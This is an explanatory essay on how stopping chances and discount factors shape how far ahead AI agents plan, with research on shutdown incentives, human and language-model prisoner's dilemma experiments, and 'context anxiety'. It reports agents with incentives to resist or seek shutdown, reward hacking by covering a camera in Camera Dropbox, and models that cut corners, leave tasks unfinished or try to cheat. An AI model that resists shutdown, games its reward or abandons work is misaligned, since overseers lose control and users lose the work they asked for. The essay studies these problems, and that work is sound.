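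Stuart Armstrong proposed compensating the agent for being shut down. In the earlier example, an agent with γ = 0.999 expects 1,000 if nothing can stop it. If it also receives 1,000 whenever someone shuts it down, its future is worth the same whatever its chance of being stopped, so it would give up no reward for protection. Such an agent violates Option Set Independence, because the compensation depends on what else it could have done. Thornley thinks the idea has some promise but notes that Nate Soares and colleagues found several ways these agents fail to be safely shutdownable. For instance, an agent indifferent to its button has no reason of its own to keep the button working.

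Thornley has since worked on agents with incomplete preferences, which compare runs only if they have the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in small grid worlds, where the agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. Training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible for the game's length, and for making each length equally likely. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

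Thorstad objects that this can lose the agent a lot of reward. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects 100, while the neutral agent chooses each game half the time and averages 50.5. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they end up in jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent likewise judges its play within each game length as if the length it controls were an outside hazard. The designers want this mistake because it removes the motive to resist shutdown.

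Thorstad also argues that the first theorem leaves out what changes when someone asks an agent to shut down. A dog may want to eat something it has found and still drop it when told to. An agent can learn from the request that continuing would be dangerous. Suppose continuing seems to be worth 100, but the agent concludes from the request that it has a 2% chance of losing 10,000. Continuing is then worth about −100, and the agent should prefer to shut down. An agent that cares about human preferences may also dislike disobedience itself.

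Thorstad's argument weakens the inference from the theorem to catastrophe, as intended, but does not refute the theorem. It suggests that an agent might prefer shutdown, or might mind manipulation and so violate one of the theorem's conditions. Thornley doubts that training can reliably produce such agents. Thorstad replies that even an imperfectly trained agent might care enough about people to stop when they urgently warn it of a catastrophe.

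Patience also matters in a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that Thorstad discusses. An agent in an unfamiliar state can shut down for good or move to other states, at least one of which it can keep revisiting. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards for being shut down and for being in the revisitable state makes shutdown no longer best, provided γ is high enough. So if every reward function that fits the agent's training is equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown, especially if there are many states it could revisit. Thorstad rejects this assumption because trained systems generalise. For example, a system that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another.

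### Avoiding or seeking the end

The examples so far mostly involve positive rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that an agent's attitude to its own end can reverse if all its rewards become negative. The paper studies AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

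In AIXI's models of its environment, the probabilities of everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. If no observation arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and never acts again. The same shortfall produces the discounting in Shapley's games, and it can depend on the agent's action.

They prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state with no exit and no reward, like the END state added to the Bellman equation. An agent with missing probability therefore acts as if death were worth 0, even if nobody programmed that value.

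Martin and colleagues then consider an agent that knows its environment and has an action that would certainly kill it. If rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, the agent avoids the fatal one. If all rewards are negative, it chooses to die, because death has value 0 and every alternative has a lower value.

This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward usually makes no difference in a task that never ends. If an agent has γ = 0.99 and nothing can stop it, subtracting 2 from every reward lowers the value of every policy by 200 and leaves their ranking unchanged. The ranking also stays the same if the agent can be stopped but can't affect the chance of it, since every policy then has the same expected length. But if the agent can affect how long it runs, the subtraction penalises long runs more than short ones. For example, take an undiscounted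 agent that earns 1 per step and has a 1% chance of being stopped at each step. After the subtraction it loses 1 per step, so its future is worth −100. Before, it would have given up some reward to keep running, but now it would accept a loss of up to 100 to be stopped at once.

Designers can cause this by accident, since many tasks have a penalty for every step to encourage speed. In the Taxi task, the reward for a delivery equals the penalty for 20 steps, so a driver more than 20 steps away would do better to crash if crashing ended the episode with no further penalty.

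Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was capable enough, and nobody would have to define in advance what counts as too capable. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and would need a safe way to end its own activity. It would also fail Thornley's requirement that an agent not try to cause its own shutdown. It would have a reason to do harm if that were the only way to get someone to press the shutdown button.

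### Confidence from surviving

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. Martin and colleagues compare its belief in the true, risky environment with its belief in a safe version that produces the same observations in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Each time the agent survives a step that might have killed it, its belief shifts towards the safe version. Only death would be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows tends to zero, even if the true risk does not.

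Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its stopping chance is 1% per step or zero. After surviving 100 steps, it gives the risky case a probability of 27%. After 460 steps, that probability is only 1%, and the agent estimates its stopping chance at 0.01% per step. An agent with Sozou's prior also lowers its estimate as it survives, but more slowly, because it gives no probability to a stopping chance of exactly zero.

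If the true chance is 1%, the agent's confidence is misplaced, but its reasoning is sound. Only about one agent in a hundred would survive 460 steps in the risky environment. Among agents that began with the same even odds and survived that long, about 99% are safe.

This confidence also affects how much reward the agent would give up for protection. With γ = 0.999, removing a 1% risk is worth 909 units of reward if the risk exists. At the start, the agent thinks there is an even chance that it does, so protection is worth half of that, about 455. After 460 steps, protection is worth only about 9. If the risk is real, the agent now gives up too little reward to protect itself and plans too far ahead.

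By surviving, the agent learns only about risks it has taken. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment where one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps. Its survival is equally likely whether or not jumping is fatal, so its belief that jumping would kill it does not change. It becomes certain that it will survive if it keeps acting as it does, but not that it would survive if it acted differently.

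An agent's age can therefore be a poor guide to the danger of a new action. Running a machine for 1,000 steps at normal speed provides little evidence about how long it would last at double speed. Similarly, an agent that has always obeyed its operators has learned little about how likely they are to stop it if it disobeys. An agent that updates a single hazard rate on age alone would treat its survival under the familiar action as evidence about the unfamiliar one.

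### Letting the discount depend on the action

Fedus and colleagues write that hazard may depend on both the policy and the environment, since a policy that leads to dangerous states exposes the agent to more risk. In their Pathworld test, the policy cannot affect the hazard per step, because it is the same on every path. If the hazard on path 4 were doubled, the path's true value would fall from 2.22 to 1.54, but the values learned in training would not change.

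The formal fix is to let the discount factor vary. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, gives every transition its own discount factor, γ(s, a, s′), that depends on the state s, action a and next state s′. A reward's weight is then the product of the discount factors on all the transitions before it. If each factor equals the chance of surviving that transition, the discounted value equals the expected total reward under the real risk of being stopped, even when the agent's actions affect that risk.

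Suppose a machine can run at three speeds, and faster running is more likely to break it:

| Speed | Reward per step | Stopping chance per step | Value with the correct discount | Value with γ = 0.99 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.1% | 500 | 50 |
| Normal | 1 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Fast | 2 | 3% | 67 | 200 |

An agent that uses a single discount factor chooses the fastest speed, which is the worst. Using the correct factor for each speed makes it choose the slowest, and also gives it the same incentive to survive as before. At normal speed, it will give up as much as 900 units of reward for protection that raises its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999.

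In White's version, an episode ends on any transition with a discount factor of 0, and the agent can go straight back to its starting state without passing through an extra END state. Shapley required a positive chance of stopping everywhere, but here most factors can be 1, as long as the policy keeps returning to a transition with a factor below 1.

An agent can exploit a discount that depends only on its state and not on the transition it makes. White tested a taxi that receives a penalty at nearly every step, with picking up the passenger treated as the end of a subtask. If the discount factor is 0 whenever the taxi is at the pick-up point with the passenger aboard, the taxi keeps leaving and returning and never delivers the passenger. Each return cuts off future penalties, so the taxi seeks this artificial ending just as Martin and colleagues' agent seeks death. Setting the factor to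 0 only for the pick-up itself solves the problem. A factor of 0.1 works slightly better, with a total penalty of 7.7 for the trip instead of 8, because the taxi then also takes into account which way it will face when it drives off.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a similar model from axioms about rational preferences, including the usual axioms of expected utility and a requirement that the agent's plans agree with its later choices. The resulting discount factor can depend on the state and the action, and it can exceed 1 for a while as long as the agent discounts in the long run. A probability of survival cannot exceed 1, so the model also covers time preferences unrelated to being stopped.

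Pitis also proves that a fixed discount factor can reproduce the value of the best policy if the rewards change to compensate. In the example with three speeds, γ can stay at 0.99 if the rewards per step become 5 for slow, 1 for normal and −8 for fast. Running slowly is then correctly worth 500 and remains the best choice, but always running fast is valued at −800 instead of its true value of 67. The adjusted rewards are calculated on the assumption that the agent will run slowly from the next step on, so they give the wrong value for a policy that does not. They can be used to choose the best action, but not to predict what an agent would lose by following a worse policy.

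Work on state-dependent discounting continues, for example in *AdaGamma* (2026). To use such discounts as survival probabilities, the agent still has to know how its actions affect its risk of being stopped, or else have a belief about the hazard of each action, including actions it has never tried.

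## Testing whether people and language models respond to the chance of ending

An experimenter can set the chance that a game ends after each round, tell the players what it is, and make sure their actions don't change it. The simplest test keeps the payoffs fixed and varies only this chance. Players who take this chance into account should care less about later rounds when it is higher.

A higher stopping chance also makes games shorter on average, and people may treat short games differently for other reasons. A good design therefore adds a control game with a known length equal to the random game's average. For example, a game with a 25% stopping chance after each round lasts four rounds on average, so its control lasts exactly four. The random game always has a 75% chance of another round, while players in the control know that the game will continue after each of the first three rounds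 and end after the fourth.

### When cooperation is worthwhile

Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

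Repetition changes this because players can respond to earlier moves. Suppose the other player follows Grim Trigger, cooperating until the opponent defects and then defecting in every remaining round. If the stopping chance is p, a player who always cooperates gets 3 per round for an average of 1/p rounds, for an expected total of 3/p. A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + (1−p)/p.

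| Stopping chance | Always cooperating | Always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Cooperation therefore pays against this opponent if the stopping chance is below 50%. For other payoffs, let R be the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and T the payoff for defecting alone. Cooperating is at least as good if R/p ≥ T + P(1−p)/p, which rearranges to

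p ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

This limit assumes an opponent who starts by cooperating. If the opponent is equally likely to follow Grim Trigger or to defect throughout, the limit in the example falls from 50% to 40%. No stopping chance is low enough to guarantee cooperation, because two players who both always defect have no reason to change.

In a game of known length, players who care only about their own points, and know this about each other, should never cooperate. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect there. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

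### Random and fixed endings with human players

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) compared random and fixed endings with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, one student rolled a four-sided die in front of the others after each round to decide whether the game continued. The chance of stopping was 100%, 50% or 25%. In the other sessions, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. Students earned real money and never played two games with the same partner.

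The table shows how many students cooperated in the first round, leaving out the first three games of each kind because the students were still learning.

| Average number of rounds | Random ending | Known length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 13% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% |

First-round cooperation was about 24 percentage points higher in the four-round games of known length than in the one-round games, although theory predicts no cooperation in either. It was another 12 points higher in games with a random ending and the same average length. Without the known-length games as a control, researchers would have attributed the whole increase to the chance of future rounds. The gap between the random-ending and known-length games also grew during play. In the fourth round, 35% of students cooperated if the game might continue, compared with 11% if they knew the round was the last.

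Overestimating the length of the random games does not explain the difference. When Dal Bó asked people to estimate how long such a game would last, 93% gave the correct average or a lower number. Behaviour also moved closer to the prediction as people played more games. Cooperation in one-round games fell from about 26% in the first game to between 5% and 7% in the tenth, but there was no such decline in games with a 25% chance of stopping.

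Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs with limits on either side of 50%. A player who defected alone earned 100 points in both. In the first set, each player earned 65 points for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, so the limit was 46%. In the second, they earned 75 and 45, so it was 55%. At a stopping chance of 50%, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. That is a large change given that the advantage of cooperating against Grim Trigger moved only from −5 points to +5. But it doesn't show that the students had worked out the limit, because the gain from defecting alone also fell from 35 points to 25, and a player could respond to that without thinking about later rounds.

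In a later experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), each person played between 23 and 77 games. Cooperation fell to low levels as people gained experience when the stopping chance was too high to support it. An earlier version of the paper emphasises that even experienced players often failed to cooperate when the stopping chance was low enough to support cooperation.

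### Random endings and shrinking payoffs

These experiments test whether people respond to a stopping chance, but not whether they treat it like a discount factor. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, compared the two directly with students at New York University. One group played a game with a 25% chance of ending after each round. Another group played four guaranteed rounds, with payoffs shrinking by 25% from one round to the next. After those four rounds, the payoffs stopped shrinking and the game had a 25% chance of ending after each round.

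A 25% chance of stopping is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.75, so any pair of strategies gives the same expected total payoffs in both games. Per round, a player earned 40 from mutual cooperation, 20 from mutual defection and 48 from defecting alone, so cooperation was worthwhile up to a stopping chance of 71%.

Even so, 75% of players cooperated in the first round when the game ended at random, compared with 53% when payoffs shrank. The difference was statistically significant.

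A third group also faced a 25% chance of stopping and no shrinking payoffs, but they played in blocks of four rounds and learned only at the end of each block whether the game had already ended. Any rounds played after the end did not count. In this group, 61% cooperated in the first round. So 14 of the 22 percentage points of difference appeared without shrinking payoffs, when the only changes were when people learned of the ending and how many rounds they had to play. The remaining 8 points may reflect a real difference in how people treat shrinking payoffs and a risk of stopping.

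The result is consistent with the equivalence, because the proof holds the environment fixed, and here the environment includes the other player. The equivalence gives the value of each strategy against each opponent, but not which opponents people will expect. Fréchette and Yuksel estimate that 14% of players always defected with the random ending, compared with 26% with shrinking payoffs, and that 32% followed Grim Trigger with the random ending, compared with 10% with shrinking payoffs. A player who expects to meet more defectors when payoffs shrink has more reason to defect in that version of the game.

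When Fréchette and Yuksel lowered the payoff for mutual cooperation to 24, the limit fell to 14%, below the stopping chance. First-round cooperation dropped to 20% with the random ending and 25% with shrinking payoffs. So people responded to the same incentive in both games, but less strongly when the payoffs shrank. Fréchette and Yuksel cite an earlier comparison in which Zwick and colleagues found that people bargained in much the same way under a risk of stopping as others had under shrinking payoffs.

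Results from a fourth group show that the future sustains cooperation only if it depends on what players do now. This group played the four rounds with shrinking payoffs, then made a single choice whose payoffs matched the value of continuing with either Grim Trigger or constant defection. Players could have used this last choice to punish earlier defections. With experience, most cooperated in it regardless of earlier play, so it did not deter early defection. Cooperation fell steeply over the first four rounds, much as it does in games of known length.

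After a longer game, players were also more likely to begin the next one by cooperating, although they had been told that the stopping chance was always 25%. An agent unsure of its hazard rate should lower its estimate after a longer game, but these players had no reason to. They may have doubted the stated chance, or simply found that cooperation had worked well in the long game. Either way, people may not base their choices on the chance the experimenter announces.

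Risk aversion could also make people behave differently in the two kinds of game, since a random ending makes the total payment vary more. Experimenters can avoid this by paying only for the last round played. The reward at delay t is the last one with probability p(1−p)^t, so the expected payment is still proportional to the discounted total, but no payment is a sum over many rounds. Fréchette and Yuksel report that an earlier experiment found no difference in behaviour between this method and paying for every round.

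### Language models in repeated games

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with stopping chances of 10%, 25% and 75%. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the first example, so cooperating could earn more points than defecting at 10% and 25% but not at 75%. Before each move, the model received the rules, the stopping chance and the match history, with instructions to maximise its total score and give its reasoning before choosing.

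Six of the seven tournaments began with two copies each of two language models and ten simple strategies such as Grim Trigger, for a total of 24 players. In each of five phases, every player met every other player, and strategies that scored well received more copies in the next phase. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Model | 10% stopping chance | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | not tested |
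| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the theory recommends. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperation could not benefit it, and selection eliminated it by the third phase of the tournament with a 75% stopping chance. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played only in the seventh tournament, with three language models and a 10% stopping chance. It cooperated 96% of the time, but a single tournament can't show how it responds to changes in the stopping chance.

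Some of these rates are hard to compare because the mix of opponents changed. By the fourth phase of the 75% tournament, 17 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini, so Gemini mostly met other defectors. This cannot explain its low rate of cooperation there, because it never cooperated after the first round of a match, even when both players had just cooperated. It must also have defected in the first round of nearly every match, before it had seen what its opponent would do.

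Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once and did not include games of known length. The change in Gemini's behaviour is too large to be due to chance, but Gemini may have been responding to the expected length of the match, as Dal Bó's students partly were. All the models are small, and the newest dates from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

### What the models wrote about the ending

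The models wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves. Two of the models that had played, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, classified a tenth of these by whether they mentioned the chance of stopping or the number of rounds left. Where the two classifiers agreed, Gemini's explanations mentioned the ending 65% of the time in the tournament with a 10% chance of stopping and a fixed starting line-up, 55% of the time when the chance was 25%, and 99% when it was 75%. The figures for the OpenAI models were 58%, 43% and 30%, but the 30% is based on only ten explanations.

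Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning influenced the moves. At a stopping chance of 25%, Gemini cooperated in 63% of cases where it mentioned the ending and 82% where it did not. The OpenAI models showed the opposite pattern overall, cooperating 91% of the time when they mentioned the ending and 84% when they did not. These are only correlations, and a model that is about to defect because its opponent defected may mention the ending as an extra reason.

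A model can mention the stopping chance in its explanation and still use it badly. In the fourth round of a match with a 25% stopping chance, for example, Gemini's explanation was that it should maximise its short-term points because the game might end and its opponent seemed likely to defect. The opponent was following Generous Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and defects only after the other player has defected, so its earlier defections were responses to Gemini's own. On average, three more rounds would have followed, which was enough to make restoring cooperation worthwhile.

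### How a model can pass without weighing the future

A model may have learned from game-theory texts that players should cooperate in long games and defect when the end is near. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised answers would not help much, because the matches had random endings and included opponents that the literature does not cover. But a model could follow the general rule without remembering any particular match, and doing so would produce Gemini's results.

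Changing the payoffs can show whether a model is calculating or relying on the rule. If the payoff for mutual defection is 2.8 instead of 1, the highest stopping chance at which cooperation is worthwhile falls from 50% to 9%. At a stopping chance of 25%, always cooperating against Grim Trigger is still worth 12, but always defecting is now worth 13.4. A model that relies on the rule would probably still cooperate. Presenting the game as a business decision, without the words "cooperate" and "defect", would also make the standard advice harder to recall.

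The wording of the prompt can also affect a model's choices, because the model may treat any prominent number as a hint about what the experimenter wants. An agent that calculates expected payoffs should act the same whether it is told that the game has a 25% chance of ending or three chances in four of continuing. Shrinking the payoffs over time instead, as Fréchette and Yuksel did, is a stricter test because it keeps the expected values the same but changes the reason later payoffs are worth less.

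A model may also treat longer relationships as deserving more trust, regardless of the expected gain. Games of known length can reveal this. If the model cooperates as much in the last round of a game known to have four rounds as in the fourth round of a game that may continue, it is not responding to the chance of further rounds.

Asking a model about its time preferences raises similar problems. It could be asked to choose between a payment of 100 in 30 days and one of 110 in 31 days, as in delay-discounting experiments with people. But the model will not receive or spend the money, so its answer may reflect what people usually choose or what finance textbooks recommend. A better test would use something that affects the model's own task, such as the number of tokens it has left to finish.

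### Agents that think they are running out of room

A long task can fill a language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Fortune (2025) reported that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it neared this limit. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it estimated that it was running out of space, even when it had plenty. This behaviour is informally called "context anxiety".

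Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the same problem in an engineering post on long coding tasks. Its engineers first tried replacing the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, which frees up space and lets the same agent continue. This did not help Sonnet 4.5 enough, so they had to start a new agent with an empty context and notes on the work so far. The problem largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the restarts then served no purpose.

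Finishing early is sensible if the agent is right about how many tokens it has left. Suppose it can produce a rough version worth 60 with 5,000 more tokens, or a complete version worth 100 with 20,000. If it has 10,000 tokens left, it should choose the rough version. If it has 50,000 but believes it has 10,000, it makes the same choice and loses 40. An agent can make this mistake without discounting at all, because the error is in its estimate of the limit. In *The model that learned to worry*, a second-hand account of Cognition's findings, fischerafael reports that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Cognition's solution was to enable a million-token context window.

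However, Anthropic's summaries should have helped more than they did if the agent was tracking only its remaining space. Signs of a long task may have remained in the summary and prompted the agent to wrap up. Neither company's account describes a controlled comparison that could distinguish these explanations.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied the behaviour in six models using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed, and their puzzles took between 7 and 4,095 moves. A panel of language models checked the reasoning for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. Such statements appeared in 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

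Answers with these statements were correct 15 percentage points less often, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. Models that made them also overestimated the tokens they had used by 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that models give up because they overestimate what a task requires. But they asked the models for these estimates after each answer was complete, so the estimates may reflect how the attempt went rather than what the model would have estimated at the start.

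Other results also fit poorly with the idea that the models were saving tokens. Correct answers that expressed worry were 54% longer than correct answers that did not, and incorrect answers that expressed worry were also longer. An agent that expected to run out of room should have written less. The worry was sometimes reasonable. At ten tokens per move, just listing the solution to the longest puzzle takes about 41,000 tokens, and the models' limits were typically between 60,000 and 128,000.

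Training can reduce the behaviour. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions without expressions of worry to puzzles with even numbers of disks, then tested it on puzzles with odd numbers. With five disks, the share of answers expressing worry fell from 28% to 12%, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Training on all correct solutions, including worried ones, lowered accuracy to 47%. The filtered training also raised accuracy on small route-finding puzzles from 3% to 30%, so the model had learned more than a list of moves.

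*Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, a newsletter article, summarises research on Claude's internal activity. The researchers found a pattern, labelled "desperate", that appears when the model recognises that it is using up its token budget. When they strengthened this pattern, Claude wrote broken code, took shortcuts and tried to cheat on programming tasks. Strengthening the pattern doesn't change how many tokens are left, so an agent can take shortcuts without working out that it is running out of tokens.

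### A test for working agents

A context limit is closer to a known ending than to a constant chance of ending. To test how an agent responds to a constant chance of ending, an experimenter could tell it that its session may end after any step and observe how often it saves its work. Suppose that saving takes one step and only saved work counts. If the session is certain to last 100 steps, the agent should save once, at the end. If the session has a 1% chance of ending after each step, an agent that waits until step 100 to save has a 37% chance of reaching that step.

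If a session has a 1% chance of stopping at each step and each save takes one step, an agent that saves after every n steps of work loses about n/2 steps of work when the session ends, and uses about 100/n steps on saving before then. The total is smallest when n is √200, or about 14. If the stopping chance falls to a tenth of that, or 0.1%, the best interval only about triples, to 45 steps. A model that just follows the common advice to save often is unlikely to adjust its interval by this much.

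The experimenter could also remove the risk and make saved work worth 1% less for each step that passes before the agent saves it, counting from the start of the session. The best intervals between saves would be the same as in the version with risk. If the agent saved more often in one version than in the other, the difference would show how much its behaviour depends on the description of the task.

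## Estimating how far ahead an agent unsure of its stopping time will plan

The best interval between saves depends on a stopping chance that the experimenter announces. Usually an agent has only a belief about its stopping chance, spread over several possibilities. If the agent cannot change that chance, this procedure gives a rough estimate of how far ahead it is worth planning:

1. List the hypotheses about how long the episode may last, each with its own stopping chance p.
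2. Give each hypothesis a probability.
3. Multiply each probability by 1/p, the expected number of steps under that hypothesis, and add up the results. For a hypothesis with a known end, use the number of steps left instead of 1/p.
4. If the agent has already survived for some time, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeat the sum.
5. For any cost the agent could pay now, add up the later returns, each multiplied by the chance of still running when it arrives. The cost is worth paying if the returns come to more.

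### A small chance of a very long episode

Suppose an agent assigns 90% probability to a stopping chance of 0.5 per step and 10% to a stopping chance of 0.001 per step. It expects to run for 2 steps in the first case and 1,000 in the second, so overall it expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101.8 steps, about 98% of which come from the less likely case.

Suppose the agent can give up 1 unit of reward now to receive 0.02 at every later step. If it were certain of the 0.5, it would expect one later step and a return of 0.02, so it would refuse. Under the mixture, it expects 100.8 later steps and a return of 2.02, so it should accept. It would break even if it assigned the long episode a probability of only 4.9%.

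Surviving makes the case for paying stronger:

| Steps survived | Chance of lasting this long | Probability that the stopping chance is 0.001 | Expected remaining steps | Expected return on paying 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 101.8 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 55% | 18% | 183 | 3.65 |
| 3 | 21% | 47% | 471 | 9.40 |
| 5 | 13% | 78% | 780 | 15.6 |
| 10 | 10% | 99% | 991 | 19.8 |

Episodes last 101.8 steps on average, but two thirds of them end within two steps. An agent that pays at the start loses money about 90% of the time, so a risk-averse agent might well refuse to pay.

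Even an agent that cares only about the average should wait if the offer stays open. Paying at once brings an expected net gain of 1.02, but planning to pay after surviving eight steps brings 1.88, because most of the short episodes end before the agent pays. So this agent would at first act as if its episode were short, and would pay only after surviving for a while. An observer who watched only the first few steps would underestimate how far ahead it plans.

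The estimate depends heavily on the lower stopping chance, which the agent knows least about. If that chance is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the agent expects 11.8 steps and should refuse the offer. If it is 0.0001, the agent expects about 1,002 steps. Surviving ten steps hardly helps the agent distinguish these values, since the chance of surviving that long is at least 90% under all three. Without records of how long other episodes lasted, a range of expected lengths is better than a single figure.

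### A ceiling of 1/p

The expected length is at most 1/p if the agent is certain that its stopping chance never falls below some value p. The chance may vary from step to step, and the agent may be unsure how. The proof extends the limit on total payments in Shapley's games to an agent that is unsure of its stopping chance. Under every hypothesis the agent gives any weight to, the chance of still running t steps from now is at most (1−p)^t. The agent's own survival function S(t) is an average over these hypotheses, so it is also at most (1−p)^t. Adding up S(t) over all steps gives the expected length, as in the model of Mandal and colleagues, and the sum is at most 1/p.

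The limit on expected remaining steps holds however long the agent has survived, because updating only shifts probability among hypotheses that all satisfy it. An agent certain that its chance of stopping at each step is at least 0.5 never expects more than two further steps, even after surviving a hundred.

An agent that is nearly certain it will stop soon can still come to plan far ahead if it keeps running. Suppose it assigns 99.9% probability to a 0.5 chance of stopping at each step, and 0.1% to a 0.001 chance. At the start, it expects to run for 3.0 steps. If it is still running after ten steps, the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and it expects to run for about 505 more. Most episodes end before then, so a designer who tested the agent only in typical episodes would miss the change.

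A limit on the expected number of steps also doesn't limit the size of the rewards. An agent with a 0.5 chance of stopping at each step will pass up an immediate reward for one ten steps away if the later reward is more than 1,024 times as large.

### Three ways to keep the horizon short

A designer might want an agent to ignore the distant future, for example so that it has no reason to work on long-term schemes. The main options are a low discount factor, a known and fixed end time, and a high chance of stopping that the agent is certain will stay high.

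A low discount factor limits how far ahead the agent plans, whatever it believes about stopping. The weight on a reward at delay t is γ^t × S(t), which is at most γ^t, so the weights never add up to more than 1/(1−γ). The designer still has to choose γ low enough. With γ = 0.99, the agent with the 90% and 10% beliefs expects 0.20 back from giving up 1 unit of reward at the start, but after four steps it expects 1.16 and makes the trade. With γ = 0.9, it never expects more than 0.18.

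The drawback is that the agent also ignores useful long-term work. In the simulation with the six-step route to a large reward, Lamont and colleagues found that agents with γ of 0.4 or less never followed the route, while those with 0.6 or more did and earned over 40 times as much. At 0.5, the agent switched erratically between the two policies. Lowering the discount factor a little can therefore have no effect on the agent's reward or eliminate nearly all of it, depending on the task.

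Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the extreme case, γ = 0, in *MONA* (2025). Their agent learns only from the reward for its current action. To make it useful for longer tasks, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later. The agent can then learn long plans, but only ones whose steps the overseer can recognise as good.

One of their tests, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world where an agent moves blocks under a camera. The agent can score honestly with one block, or cover the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the test and found cheating in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and in none with the short-sighted method. In another experiment, a language model wrote test cases and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests, while the short-sighted method produced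 better programs, so a short horizon can make an agent more useful when the reward is faulty.

The overseer has to do the planning that the agent no longer does. Leike, Krueger and colleagues noted in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that short-sighted training leaves users to work out which actions will turn out well and to prevent bad long-term effects. Farquhar and colleagues add that the agent will miss excellent strategies that no human understands, so they did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025. The method also fails if the overseer waits to see how an action turns out before approving it, because the reward for the action then depends on its later outcome.

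An agent with a known, fixed end time keeps to its plans, unlike one that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. But Lattimore and Hutter point out that the designer has to know the right lifetime beforehand. If the designer sets the end too early, the agent won't start work it couldn't finish by then.

The agent's willingness to invest also falls as the end approaches. Suppose the episode ends after ten steps and the agent can give up 1 at any step to receive 0.2 at every later step. Investing at the first step returns a total of 1.8. Investing at the sixth step or later returns at most 0.8, so the agent stops investing by then and perhaps stops maintaining its equipment too.

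A fixed end stops limiting how far ahead the agent plans if the agent doubts it. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the operators will extend the run by 1,000 steps, then even at the tenth step it expects ten more on average, and giving up 1 now returns 2 in expectation. The agent would have good reason for this doubt if the operators sometimes extended runs.

A high stopping chance avoids this last-minute change in behaviour, since the agent always has the same expected time left. But the designer must actually stop the agent that often, or it will eventually learn that the true chance is lower. A stopping chance of 0.1 gives the same expected horizon as γ = 0.9, but an agent that must survive this chance 20 times to complete a task will succeed only 12% of the time. An agent with γ = 0.9 and no risk of being stopped completes the task whenever it chooses to do it. An agent that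 can lower its stopping chance may also have a strong incentive to do so, whereas a low discount factor weakens that incentive.

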